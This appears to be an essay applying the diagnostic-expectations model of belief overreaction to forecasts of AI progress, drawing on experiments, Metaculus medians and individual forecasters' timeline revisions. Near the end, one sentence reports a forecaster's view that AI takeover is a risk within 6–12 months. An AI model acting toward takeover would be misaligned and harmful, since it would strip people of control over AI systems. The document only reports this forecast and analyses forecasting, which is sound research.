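Spencer Kwon and Johnny Tang studied how share prices respond to different categories of company news. As Augenblick and colleagues summarise it, investors overreact more to categories in which past outcomes have included more extreme outliers. This explanation is sometimes an alternative to the signal-strength theory, but Kwon and Tang derived it from diagnostic expectations, so it doesn't contradict that model.

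The yes-or-no formula shows how. Suppose one announcement raises the chance of a $10 million gain from 1% to 2%, and another raises the chance of a $1 million gain from 50% to 60%. Both add $100,000 to the expected gain. With θ = 1, investors respond to the first as if the chance had risen to 4%, which would add almost $300,000 to the expected gain, and to the second as if it had risen to 69%, which would add about $190,000. The rare outcome doubles in probability, so it is much more representative of the news. The theory of Augenblick and colleagues can also accommodate the finding, because outliers could lead people to expect all news in that category to be strong.

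### Vivid events and irrelevant details

Tversky and Kahneman described another shortcut, availability, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they recall examples. In the diagnostic model, an outcome comes to mind because news has made it more likely. Under availability, it may come to mind because it was frightening or people have heard about it many times. Repeated news can help distinguish the two explanations, since a second report of the same facts doesn't change the rational forecast. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which investors responded to repeated company news and to statistics that only summarised published data. A diagnostic forecaster who had seen the original figures would not treat either as news. However, some investors may have missed the original, so this evidence for availability is only suggestive.

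Albertazzi and colleagues ran an experiment on whether a story changes how people use evidence. The main effect was that irrelevant details led people to discard evidence they already had.

Participants repeatedly estimated the probability that one of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Some clues named a suspect. Others were useless descriptions of the investigation, which participants knew were equally likely whoever was guilty. A second group read the same story but was told there was no new information instead of being given useless clues. A third group solved the same problem with coloured balls from an urn, where white balls were useless. The table shows what happened after useless clues, messages or white balls.

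| | Story with useless clues | Urn | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants revised their belief | 76% of the time | 64% | 62% |
| Average size of revision, in percentage points | 14.2 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Participants who tended to reset to 50% | 37% | 22% | 9% |

Many participants returned to exactly 50% after a useless clue, even when earlier clues had pointed strongly to one suspect. This amounts to complete base-rate neglect, and it resembles the 50% that people gave for Dick. The story alone can't explain this, because participants almost never reset their estimates when the same story had no useless clues.

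Diagnostic expectations allow some revision without news. A person who went to 84% after the last clue, when 69% was correct, would fall back to 69% when no news followed. This might account for some of the small revisions after "no information" messages, but it can't explain a return to 50%, or why a useless clue had more effect than a message with no clue. Simulations by Albertazzi and colleagues suggest that resets would delay decisions because people would need more evidence to become confident, whereas diagnostic expectations make people confident too quickly.

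### Do the experiments support a general rule?

Many experiments have produced results inconsistent with a constant θ. In *Why Diagnostic Expectations Cannot Replace REH* (the rational expectations hypothesis), Frydman and Frydman (2022) argue that the original experiments never supported a general rule of predictable overreaction. Their argument has four steps.

1. What people find representative depends on how they interpret the situation. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1972 that no general definition was available.
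2. In an experiment, the psychologist can shape that interpretation. Linda's history of activism invites a comparison with women who have no such history. An economist can't control what investors compare the latest figures with.
3. Gennaioli and Shleifer fill this gap by assumption. Their investors compare the correct outlook today with the correct outlook one period ago, and only news can make the two differ.
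4. Overreaction to news therefore follows from the choice of comparison and not from the psychology. A different comparison would produce underreaction in some periods.

The first two steps are right, and the third is a fair description of the standard model. The fourth is partly right, but the example Frydman and Frydman use to support it has problems. They take the comparison from a 1998 model by Nicholas Barberis, Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in which investors wrongly believe that company earnings switch between two patterns. Suppose true persistence is 0.8, the latest value is +1, θ is 0.5, and people compare the correct outlook with a mistaken one based on a persistence of 0.9. The diagnostic formula moves the forecast away from the mistaken one, to about 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) = 0.75, which is indeed too low. But an investor who held the mistaken view, as investors do in the 1998 model,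 would forecast 0.9. Frydman and Frydman's version is a different and psychologically less plausible theory, in which the investor knows the correct forecast and exaggerates its difference from the mistaken one.

Frydman and Frydman also count any forecast below the rational one as an underreaction. But a forecast that is too low after bad news is normally called an overreaction, so some of their underreactions are not really exceptions. The 0.75 in the example above is a real exception, and it supports their basic point that the formula doesn't guarantee overreaction until someone specifies the comparison.

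The best reply is that economists can use real forecasts to test last period's outlook as the comparison, as Bordalo and colleagues did with series that reverse. An arbitrary comparison would have been unlikely to predict excessive pessimism in those series. This defends the diagnostic model as a testable theory of some forecasts, but it doesn't justify applying the model to every market without further evidence.

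Some of the model's creators have since turned to explaining the influence of context. In *How People Use Statistics* (2023), Bordalo, Gennaioli, Shleifer and others find that many people solve an inference problem by using one number and ignoring the rest. Those who notice the base rate stick to it and underreact, while those who notice the evidence overreact, so the average answer depends on the size of each group. In a later version (2025), Kwon, Shleifer and their coauthors report that answers also shift with irrelevant changes in the problem's description. The researchers largely concede that interpretation matters, but they try to predict which features people will notice, which Frydman and Frydman's alternative doesn't do.

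Differences between people also make a single rule unlikely. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) reports a laboratory test designed to separate many biases, each of which appeared in some participants. Most averaged out across the group, but base-rate neglect did not. A value of θ estimated from average forecasts may therefore describe few individual forecasters.

The table lists a case that separates each rival from diagnostic expectations with a comparison one period old.

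| Rival explanation | Separating case | Rival predicts | Diagnostic model predicts | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical extrapolation | A rise that makes a fall likely | Too much optimism | Too much pessimism | Diagnostic model |
| Overconfidence | Precise news that everyone sees | No overreaction | Overreaction | Diagnostic model, weakly |
| Exaggerated persistence with slow learning | Consensus after a large shock | Too little reaction, then too much | No switch | Rival |
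| Imperfect memory | Shocks that vanish at once | Overreaction | No reaction | Rival, in experiments |
| Misjudged strength | Strong evidence, two outcomes | Underreaction | Overreaction | Rival |
| Attention plus imprecise calculation | Two outcomes compared with three or more | Underreaction, then overreaction | Overreaction in both | Rival, which includes representativeness |
| Availability | Repeated old news | Overreaction | No reaction | Rival, weakly |
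| Resets after irrelevant details | A clue that fits both suspects equally | Return to 50% | Return to the rational belief | Rival, mainly in stories |

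## What the model says about an AI demonstration

A capability demonstration is a public event, such as a model release, test result or proof, that shows what an AI system can do. Diagnostic expectations are one explanation for why someone might expect too much of AI after seeing an impressive demonstration. The argument has four premises.

1. The demonstration is news, so it changes the rational forecast.
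2. It raises the probability of some outcomes, such as the early arrival of very capable AI, by a larger proportion than others.
3. Those outcomes come to mind too easily, and forecasters give them too much weight.
4. The resulting forecast goes beyond the rational one.

If all four hold, forecasters overreact to demonstrations because of representativeness. But people can also expect too much of AI for other reasons, so excessive optimism alone does not support the argument.

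### Striking results and informative ones

In the model, a demonstration affects beliefs only by changing the rational forecast, however impressive it looks. An event that everyone expected can't change that forecast much. If a rational forecaster gave the event a probability of q, then by Bayes' rule, seeing it multiplies the probability of any other outcome by at most 1/q. Seeing an event that had a 95% chance can therefore raise a 30% probability to at most 31.6%.

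Suppose the rational probability that AI can run a small company by a certain date is 30%. Forecasters are almost sure that an AI system will prove a famous conjecture this year, whether or not AI can run a company by then. They are much less sure what a dull table in a technical report will show about how often AI systems correct their own mistakes. The table below uses invented probabilities for each event.

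| Event | Chance if AI will be able to run a company | Chance if it won't | Rational belief afterwards | Diagnostic, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expected proof appears | 99% | 97% | 30.4% | 30.9% |
| The report shows good error correction | 60% | 30% | 46% | 63% |
| The expected proof fails to appear | 1% | 3% | 12.5% | 4.5% |

The proof would make headlines but barely changes either forecast, while the dull report makes the diagnostic forecaster overshoot by 17 percentage points. The model also predicts a strong overreaction when the expected proof doesn't appear, even though there is nothing striking to see. If vividness drove beliefs, people would respond most to the proof.

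Whether a demonstration is news also depends on what the forecaster already knew. A researcher who saw the result before publication learns nothing from the announcement, while someone who last read about AI two years ago may learn a lot. Both can be rational, so a strong public reaction to something experts expected isn't necessarily biased.

A forum post, *The 99th percentile illusion in AI*, argues that public belief follows the most impressive current AI results because companies, media and users all choose to show them. This selection can mislead people even without representativeness. Suppose an AI system's success rate on a task is equally likely to be 50% or 5%, and its developer makes 100 attempts and publishes a video of one success. Even at the lower rate, the chance of at least one success is 99.4%, so the video should raise the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to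 50.1%. A diagnostic forecaster with θ = 1 who knows about the 100 attempts would estimate 50.3%. Someone who thinks the video shows a single random attempt would estimate 91%, even with θ = 0.

### A worked example with arrival dates

Forecasts of when something will happen fit the premise that some outcomes gain more probability than others well. The example below applies the model's formula to invented numbers and is not a published result.

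Suppose a certain kind of AI has a constant chance of arriving each year, and a demonstration shortens the rational mean wait from 20 years to 15. The yearly rate of arrival is one divided by the mean wait, so it rises from r₀ = 1/20 (5%) to r = 1/15 (6.7%). With a constant rate r, the probability of arrival around time t is proportional to exp(−rt). As with the bell curve, the formula gives the new and old versions the powers 1 + θ and −θ, so the result is proportional to

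exp{−[(1 + θ)r − θr₀]t},

which is again a distribution with a constant rate:

believed rate = r + θ × (r − r₀).

With θ = 0.5, the believed rate is 7.5% and the mean wait is 13.3 years. With θ = 1, the rate is 8.3% and the mean wait is 12 years. Bordalo and colleagues note that their linear formula extends to exponential distributions like the one here. In this example the formula applies to the rate, and applying it to the mean wait instead would give 12.5 and 10 years, which exaggerates the distortion.

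Disappointments have a larger effect on the mean wait. If bad news lengthened the rational wait from 15 years to 20, a diagnostic forecaster with θ = 1 would expect to wait 30 years. If the rational wait doubled, the believed rate would fall to zero and the formula would stop working.

The next table shows how the good news affects the chance of arrival within various periods.

| Chance of arrival within | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
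|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, before the demonstration | 9.5% | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| Rational, afterwards | 12.5% | 49% | 74% | 93% |
| Diagnostic, θ = 0.5 | 13.9% | 53% | 78% | 95% |
| Diagnostic, θ = 1 | 15.4% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| Diagnostic (θ = 1) divided by rational | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

The demonstration raises the arrival rate by a third, which raises the chance of arrival in the next few weeks by the same proportion. Later dates gain less, because a higher rate also makes it more likely that the AI will already have arrived by then. Dates more than about 17 years away become less likely. The earliest dates are therefore the most representative of the news, and a diagnostic forecaster overstates their probability by the largest proportion. In percentage points, the overstatement is largest for the chance that the AI arrives within about 13 years.

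With a constant rate and θ = 1, the inflation in this example can't exceed 25%. It can be much greater when early arrival starts out very unlikely. Suppose the possible dates instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, and the demonstration moves its centre from 20 years away to 18. A diagnostic forecaster with θ = 1 centres the curve on 16 years. The rational chance of arrival within eight years is 2.3%, but this forecaster estimates 5.5%. Someone who worries mainly about very early arrival could therefore be far too alarmed even though their average date is only two years off.

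Suppose again that the rate is constant, and that a year passes without the AI arriving or any other news. The probability of every remaining date is multiplied by the same factor, so a diagnostic forecaster who compares the current outlook with that of a year earlier has nothing to exaggerate. With θ = 1, this forecaster now expects to wait another 15 years, as a rational one does. The diagnostic forecaster's expected date, counted from the demonstration, has moved from year 12 to year 16, while the rational date has moved only from year 15 to year 16.

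### What people infer from one AI answer

A diagnostic forecaster exaggerates only real changes in probability. If an AI's mathematical proof contains no information about whether robots will learn plumbing, the forecaster won't change their forecast for plumbing. Researchers have tested whether people reason this way by studying how they generalise from one AI success or failure to other tasks.

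Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them an answer to a different question and asked again. The questions came from 79 tasks, including academic subjects and reasoning puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers looked for pairs that were more likely to change beliefs and collected 18,972 responses. A statistical model fitted to these responses estimated that people had, on average, a 46% chance of changing their belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a correct one. This makes sense if people expected most answers to be correct, because a correct answer would then give them little new information. However, rational people would show the same asymmetry, so it isn't evidence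 of representativeness.

Vafa and colleagues also compared these predicted beliefs with the performance of eight language models. For users who need only 50% confidence before relying on a model, beliefs matched performance best for GPT-4, the most capable of the eight. For users who need 99% confidence, the match was worst for GPT-4 (0.379 on a scale from zero to one, against 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca). The difference is small, but it suggests that people became overconfident about the larger model. However, beliefs can be too high without having moved too far in response to the answer people saw.

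*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that people judge AI by human standards of difficulty. In 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them, and did no better on problems people find easy than on those they find hard. Participants nevertheless expected it to do better on the easy ones. Participants then saw its result on one problem and estimated its chance of solving another. The paper's regressions imply that success on a problem that 87% of people fail raised this estimate by about 13 percentage points more than success on one that 7% of people fail. Failure lowered the estimate more when the problem was easy.

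Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people apply Bayes' rule correctly and are mistaken only in thinking that what is hard for people is hard for AI. The resulting beliefs can look like overreaction to a striking success. An invented example shows how the mistake about difficulty differs from representativeness. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong one solves 90% of problems and a weak one 60%, however hard people find them. Someone who judges difficulty by human standards believes that a strong system solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and that a weak system solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones. The table shows the believed probability, after one result, that the system is strong.

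| Result | Rational | Diagnostic, θ = 1 | Judging by human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 69% | 86% |
| Solves an easy problem | 60% | 69% | 52% |
| Fails a hard problem | 20% | 6% | 31% |
| Fails an easy problem | 20% | 6% | 17% |

The diagnostic forecaster overreacts equally to results on hard and easy problems, because both are equally informative about this system. Someone who judges by human difficulty overreacts to successes on hard problems and failures on easy ones, and underreacts to successes on easy problems and failures on hard ones. The participants' estimates depended on human difficulty, which supports Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation.

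Representativeness could still play a part. According to Bordalo and colleagues, diagnostic expectations would distort a person's subjective beliefs much as they distort true probabilities. Someone could therefore misjudge how informative a hard problem is and then exaggerate the conclusion, which in this example would raise the 86% to 97%. Researchers could detect this only by measuring how informative participants thought each result was.

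In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants choose 60 times between an AI system and a person. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Participants learned whether each choice had succeeded, and at the end they decided whom to use for each kind of problem. When the AI had a name and other human touches, 34% of participants chose it for both kinds, against 15% when it appeared as a "black box". Each condition had fewer than 60 people, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Choosing the AI for easy problems was an error, since people solved more of them. In the simplest diagnostic model, overreaction to one result disappears when the next arrives, so an error that persists after 60 results looks more like a mistaken assumption. Giving the AI a name also provides no news about its performance, so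 it shouldn't affect a diagnostic forecaster.

A third experiment tested reactions to strange mistakes. Parents saw equally useless answers from a parenting chatbot, but some were more reasonable misunderstandings than others. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Parents' beliefs about the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the less reasonable mistakes, and 39% of the parents who saw these mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. However, the less reasonable answers may also be more informative about the chatbot's quality, so the larger fall may not be an overreaction.

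Newer results suggest that a task's difficulty for humans matters less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for success. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports that people rated an AI system at about 95 when it detected everyone, but only about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible. Difficulty for humans affected the ratings somewhat but did not explain most of this drop.

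*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls the inference from one narrow success to broad competence a fallacy of composition, and suggests that thinking of AI as humanlike may make the error worse. Someone who makes this error may treat an AI's mathematical proof as evidence that it can do office work, even if the proof has no bearing on that. That belief would lack the kernel of truth that diagnostic expectations require.

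### Do people revise too far?

The most direct measurement of revision size found underreaction. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated AI assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After each answer, participants learned whether it was correct and estimated the chance that the next one would be. They revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. The Bayesian benchmark relied partly on participants' own statements about how much one success or failure would change their estimates. A diagnostic forecaster would have revised about 1 + θ times as far as the benchmark.

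Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67% of the estimates behind this average did not change at all. Among those that did, revisions were about 0.95 times the benchmark, compared with 0.49 overall. They warn against concluding that people who revised were nearly rational, because this calculation leaves out everyone who failed to react. Even so, the figure is below one, and a positive θ would require it to be above one.

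In the same experiment, beliefs carried over between tasks. An estimate that was 10 points higher at the end of one task raised the opening estimate for the next by three to four points. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants used the same assistant throughout and did not know that the experimenters had set its accuracy separately for each task.

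Bids in the diagram experiment also changed surprisingly little. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had observed would value it at 45 cents after seeing one error in ten attempts and 25 cents after seeing five, but average bids fell only from 27 cents to 21. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and may have doubted that they could do this well regardless of how many errors they had seen.

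People can also underestimate AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes errors in both directions and cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided an algorithmic forecaster after seeing it perform, even when it had outperformed a human.

These experiments don't rule out overreaction to a major demonstration. They mostly used single answers from older or simulated systems, and participants usually judged only whether another answer would be correct. Forecasts of arrival dates involve many possible outcomes, and Ba and colleagues found that people tend to overreact when there are three or more. Still, the experiments don't directly support the premise that people revise too far.

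A forecaster who exaggerates the evidence may still not end up too optimistic. Suppose a demonstration should raise a probability from 20% to 40%, but the forecaster starts at 5%. Bayes' rule would raise their estimate to 12%, and diagnostic updating with θ = 1 would raise it to 27%, still below the correct 40%. If forecasters have been underestimating AI progress, an exaggerated response to a demonstration could make their forecasts more accurate.

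### What would count as support

To support the argument, researchers would need to find all of the following in forecasts made around AI demonstrations.

- **Right direction.** Forecasts should move the same way as the rational forecast. Nearly every theory predicts this, but it would count against the idea that optimism about AI has nothing to do with what AI can do.
- **Excess size.** After an upward revision, outcomes should on average fall short of the forecast. Bordalo and colleagues note that few surveys ask the same people repeatedly about the same future date, which this test requires. Forecasts of next year's test scores would suit it better than forecasts of events decades away, whose errors nobody can measure yet.
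- **Partial reversal without bad news.** In the arrival-date example with θ = 1, the expected wait should fall from 20 years to 12 and then return to 15. A return to 20 would suggest that people had forgotten the demonstration or stopped believing it. Researchers would also have to check that no bad news had arrived, since forecasters should retreat if independent tests reveal flaws.
- **Dependence on the comparison point.** Suppose the rational mean wait was 25 years a year ago, 20 years last month and 15 years today. With θ = 1, a forecaster who compares today's outlook with last month's expects to wait 12 years, and one who compares it with last year's expects 10.7. Reminding people of the older outlook should therefore make them more optimistic, even if they already knew it.

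Rival explanations share some of these predictions but not all of them.

| Situation | Rational | Diagnostic | Judging by human difficulty | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking result that everyone expected | Almost no change | Almost no change | Almost no change | Large change |
| Dull result that shifts the odds | Correct change | Too much change | Depends on how hard the task is for people | Too little change |
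| A period without news | Change remains | Part of the change reverses | Change remains | Change fades with memory |
| Reminder of an older outlook | No effect | Larger change | No effect | No effect |

The reminder is the most useful test because researchers could see its effect immediately, without waiting for the AI to arrive. None of the AI experiments described here varied the comparison this way.

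## How forecasts and prices moved after AI demonstrations

If people overreact to AI demonstrations as diagnostic expectations predict, their forecasts should move too far after each one and then partly reverse, even without bad news. Many people have published dated forecasts of AI progress since 2020, so we can look for this pattern. Most of these forecasts concern events that have not happened yet, so researchers cannot yet run the usual test, which compares revisions with later forecast errors. But an overreaction also affects the next revision, which they can observe much sooner.

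### Comparing one revision with the next

Suppose someone repeatedly forecasts the same outcome, and let N₁ and N₂ be the news in two successive periods. When the second piece of news arrives, a diagnostic forecaster exaggerates it and stops exaggerating the first. The revision is therefore

(1 + θ)N₂ − θN₁.

The previous revision contained +(1 + θ)N₁, so the two tend to have opposite signs. If news is equally variable in every period, the linear formula implies that the correlation between successive revisions is

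−θ(1 + θ) ÷ [(1 + θ)² + θ²],

which is −0.3 when θ is 0.5 and −0.4 when θ is 1. For a rational forecaster it is zero. For someone who underreacts it is positive, because the neglected part of each piece of news enters the forecast later. Comparing the news with older information delays the reversal, so the correlation between neighbouring revisions becomes zero, but it never becomes positive.

Forecasts of arrival dates need careful interpretation because a year in which nothing happens moves the expected date later even for a rational forecaster. The direction of revisions can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) links to Gregory Lewis's argument that rational predictions often update predictably. If an event has a 10% chance of happening this year, its probability will drift down to zero nine times out of ten. Most revisions will predictably be downward, but they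 are small, and the rare jump to 100% balances them.

### The Metaculus crowd

The website Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a consensus forecast. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked users when a single system would pass a set of tests that includes a mathematics exam and a difficult video game. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) sets a harder standard, which includes assembling a car from instructions. The table gives the median predicted date for each question at various times, along with the latest major AI release if one came shortly before.

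| Date of forecast | Recent release | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | | 2050 | |
| August 2020 | GPT-3 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | | 2047 | |
| Early 2022 | | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 21 April 2022 | DALL-E 2, PaLM, Chinchilla | January 2032 | |
| 19 June 2022 | Gato | January 2029 | |
| 31 October 2022 | | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | ChatGPT | October 2027 | |
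| Spring 2023 | GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| 2025 | | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| 2026, earlier reading | | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 2026, later reading | | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The first reversal looks most like the model's prediction. According to comments on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), the forecast date for weakly general AI was 2032 in August 2020, a few months after OpenAI published its language model GPT-3, and had moved to 2047 by October 2021. The passage of time explains only about 14 months of this 15-year shift. One commenter wondered whether forecasters had been disappointed that no GPT-4 appeared. Another comment, on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, discussed a similar shift on the harder question and recalled 2021 as a year of strong research results, which would mean the forecast moved later without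 bad news.

The episode looks like a diagnostic overreaction, but the evidence for it is weak. When an overreaction reverses, the forecast moves closer to the truth, and this one seems to have moved further away. The later of the two 2026 readings on Metaculus puts the date at September 2027, so the forecast of 2032 now looks better than the 2047 that replaced it. The crowd also grew from about 20 people to 747 by spring 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and newcomers with different views could have moved the median even if nobody changed their mind.

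#### April 2022

In April 2022 the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI moved from the 2040s to 2033 in about a week. OpenAI had just released results from its image generator DALL-E 2, Google from its language model PaLM, and DeepMind had published its Chinchilla paper, which suggested that developers had been training language models inefficiently. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) doubted that this was enough news to halve the expected wait, since the previous decade had produced four or five equally exciting results. It suggested an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it. Many Metaculus users read the forum LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published a very pessimistic essay about AI that contained little new information about when it would arrive.

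A cascade would be an overreaction, but not one caused by representativeness. Under either explanation, we would expect the forecast date to move later again, but it kept getting earlier. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) recorded it as January 2032 on 21 April and January 2029 on 19 June. Between those readings, DeepMind published Gato, a single system that could both handle text and play video games. The question requires one system to do both, so Gato was relevant new information, and it arrived before any reversal could show. We can say at most that April's move to an earlier date didn't prove excessive, and if anything this looks like underreaction.

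A crowd median can be noisy. In the same readings, the date moved from November to June 2032 in under three hours on 19 April. People write about the largest moves, and Astral Codex Ten discussed April 2022 because it was the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. A move chosen for its size probably contains some random error in the same direction, so part of it should disappear later even if nobody overreacts to news. Researchers therefore need to choose the demonstrations before they see how forecasts respond.

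#### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT was probably the most widely noticed AI release of the period, yet it hardly affected this forecast. The forecast date was 2028 at the end of October 2022 and 30 October 2027 on 9 December, nine days after the release. New Savanna commented that ChatGPT had moved the date little, if at all. People who followed the field already knew what similar models could do, so they learned little from the release. The weak reaction is evidence against vividness as an explanation, at least for these forecasters, but it does not support overreaction.

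After GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, the crowd's median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI moved to January 2026. By autumn 2025 it had returned to October 2027, within two weeks of where it had stood just after ChatGPT. January 2026 then passed without the question resolving. The passage of time can explain the retreat, so the retreat alone doesn't show that forecasters overreacted to GPT-4. In April 2023 the median wait was 33 months. If the chance of arrival is constant each month, a rational forecaster who learned nothing new would still give a median wait of 33 months in October 2025, which puts the date at July 2028. The crowd's median wait was only 24 months, so it had become more optimistic since April 2023. A single missed median is also weak evidence of overreaction, because half of all outcomes should come after the median.

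A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* fitted a line to forecasts of general AI and found that the expected date had moved 5.5 years earlier per year, which implied arrival on 9 October 2025. Using only forecasts made from 2022 onwards, the rate was 16 years per year and the implied date was 31 October 2023. The crowd's repeated moves in one direction suggest that it had been reacting too slowly, but both implied dates have passed, and anyone who had mechanically extrapolated those moves to correct the crowd's forecasts would have overcorrected by a wide margin.

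### Individual forecasters

Crowd medians can't show whether any individual overreacted, especially since a consensus can move slowly even when its members overreact. The records of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are more useful. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, Lifland listed their past median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

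| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo brought his date forward by about 20 years in 2020. The Metaculus crowd moved its date later in 2021, but he did not. His November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", not for AGI. Lifland moved more slowly. In July 2022 he wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH, a mathematics test, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. His median fell to 2050 that month, to 2038 by January 2024 and to 2032 by the end of 2024.

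The full list includes some dates missing from the table and a further revision of about a year and a half in April 2026. Excluding updates that left the median unchanged, Lifland revised his forecast in the same direction as the time before in five cases out of seven, and Kokotajlo did so in six out of eight. Diagnostic forecasters who compare the current outlook with the previous one should usually reverse direction instead. This is only modest evidence of underreaction, because the sample is tiny, the intervals are irregular, and the two men share information and sometimes changed their definitions.

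Their shift to later dates during 2025 fits the diagnostic model better. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been good reasons to expect very fast progress that year. By one measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, but there were no very large jumps. After talking to Greenblatt in August, Kokotajlo put his median at the end of 2029. Forecasts that move later while progress is faster than usual resemble the model's reversal after good news. But a rational forecaster who had given some probability to a very large jump should also expect AGI later when none comes. Lifland also cited specific bad news, including errors in his group's forecasting model.

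The wider pattern is similar. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* compares repeated forecasts by named people. Most moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024, nearly all moved them further away in 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them closer again. The comparison had to treat some rather different definitions of AGI as equivalent. The move to later dates in 2025 could be a sign that forecasters had overreacted earlier. But the move back in 2026 suggests that the 2025 change was a mistake, which could be evidence of underreaction.

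### Successive revisions in 2026

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published several forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

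The April revision partly reflected one striking demonstration. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he relaxed his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, and now thought one year would be enough. If this was an overreaction, he should have later pushed his forecast date back. Four months later he had instead brought it forward by seven or eight months, though by then he had new evidence.

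In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. They felt somewhat more confident than before because three methods of forecasting when the automated coder would arrive gave similar dates. Less than three months later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

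The group then moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029, and the other authors expected it later. In November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The August forecast looks like underreaction to evidence already available, although 4% events sometimes happen even when a forecaster is well calibrated. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

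Lifland and colleagues used several methods to check whether the November revision was itself too large. When they kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their forecast of 2027 is therefore within the range of their own calculations. If the revision was a diagnostic overreaction, their dates should move part of the way back in the coming months without bad news, but it is too early to tell.

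Other forecasters responded to the same report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano now sees a risk of AI takeover within 6–12 months and that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many people remain sceptical. Because these forecasters reacted to the same report and often read one another, their revisions are closer to one observation than to several. The report was a technical assessment rather than a public spectacle, so vividness does not explain their reaction well.

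### Forecasts with known outcomes

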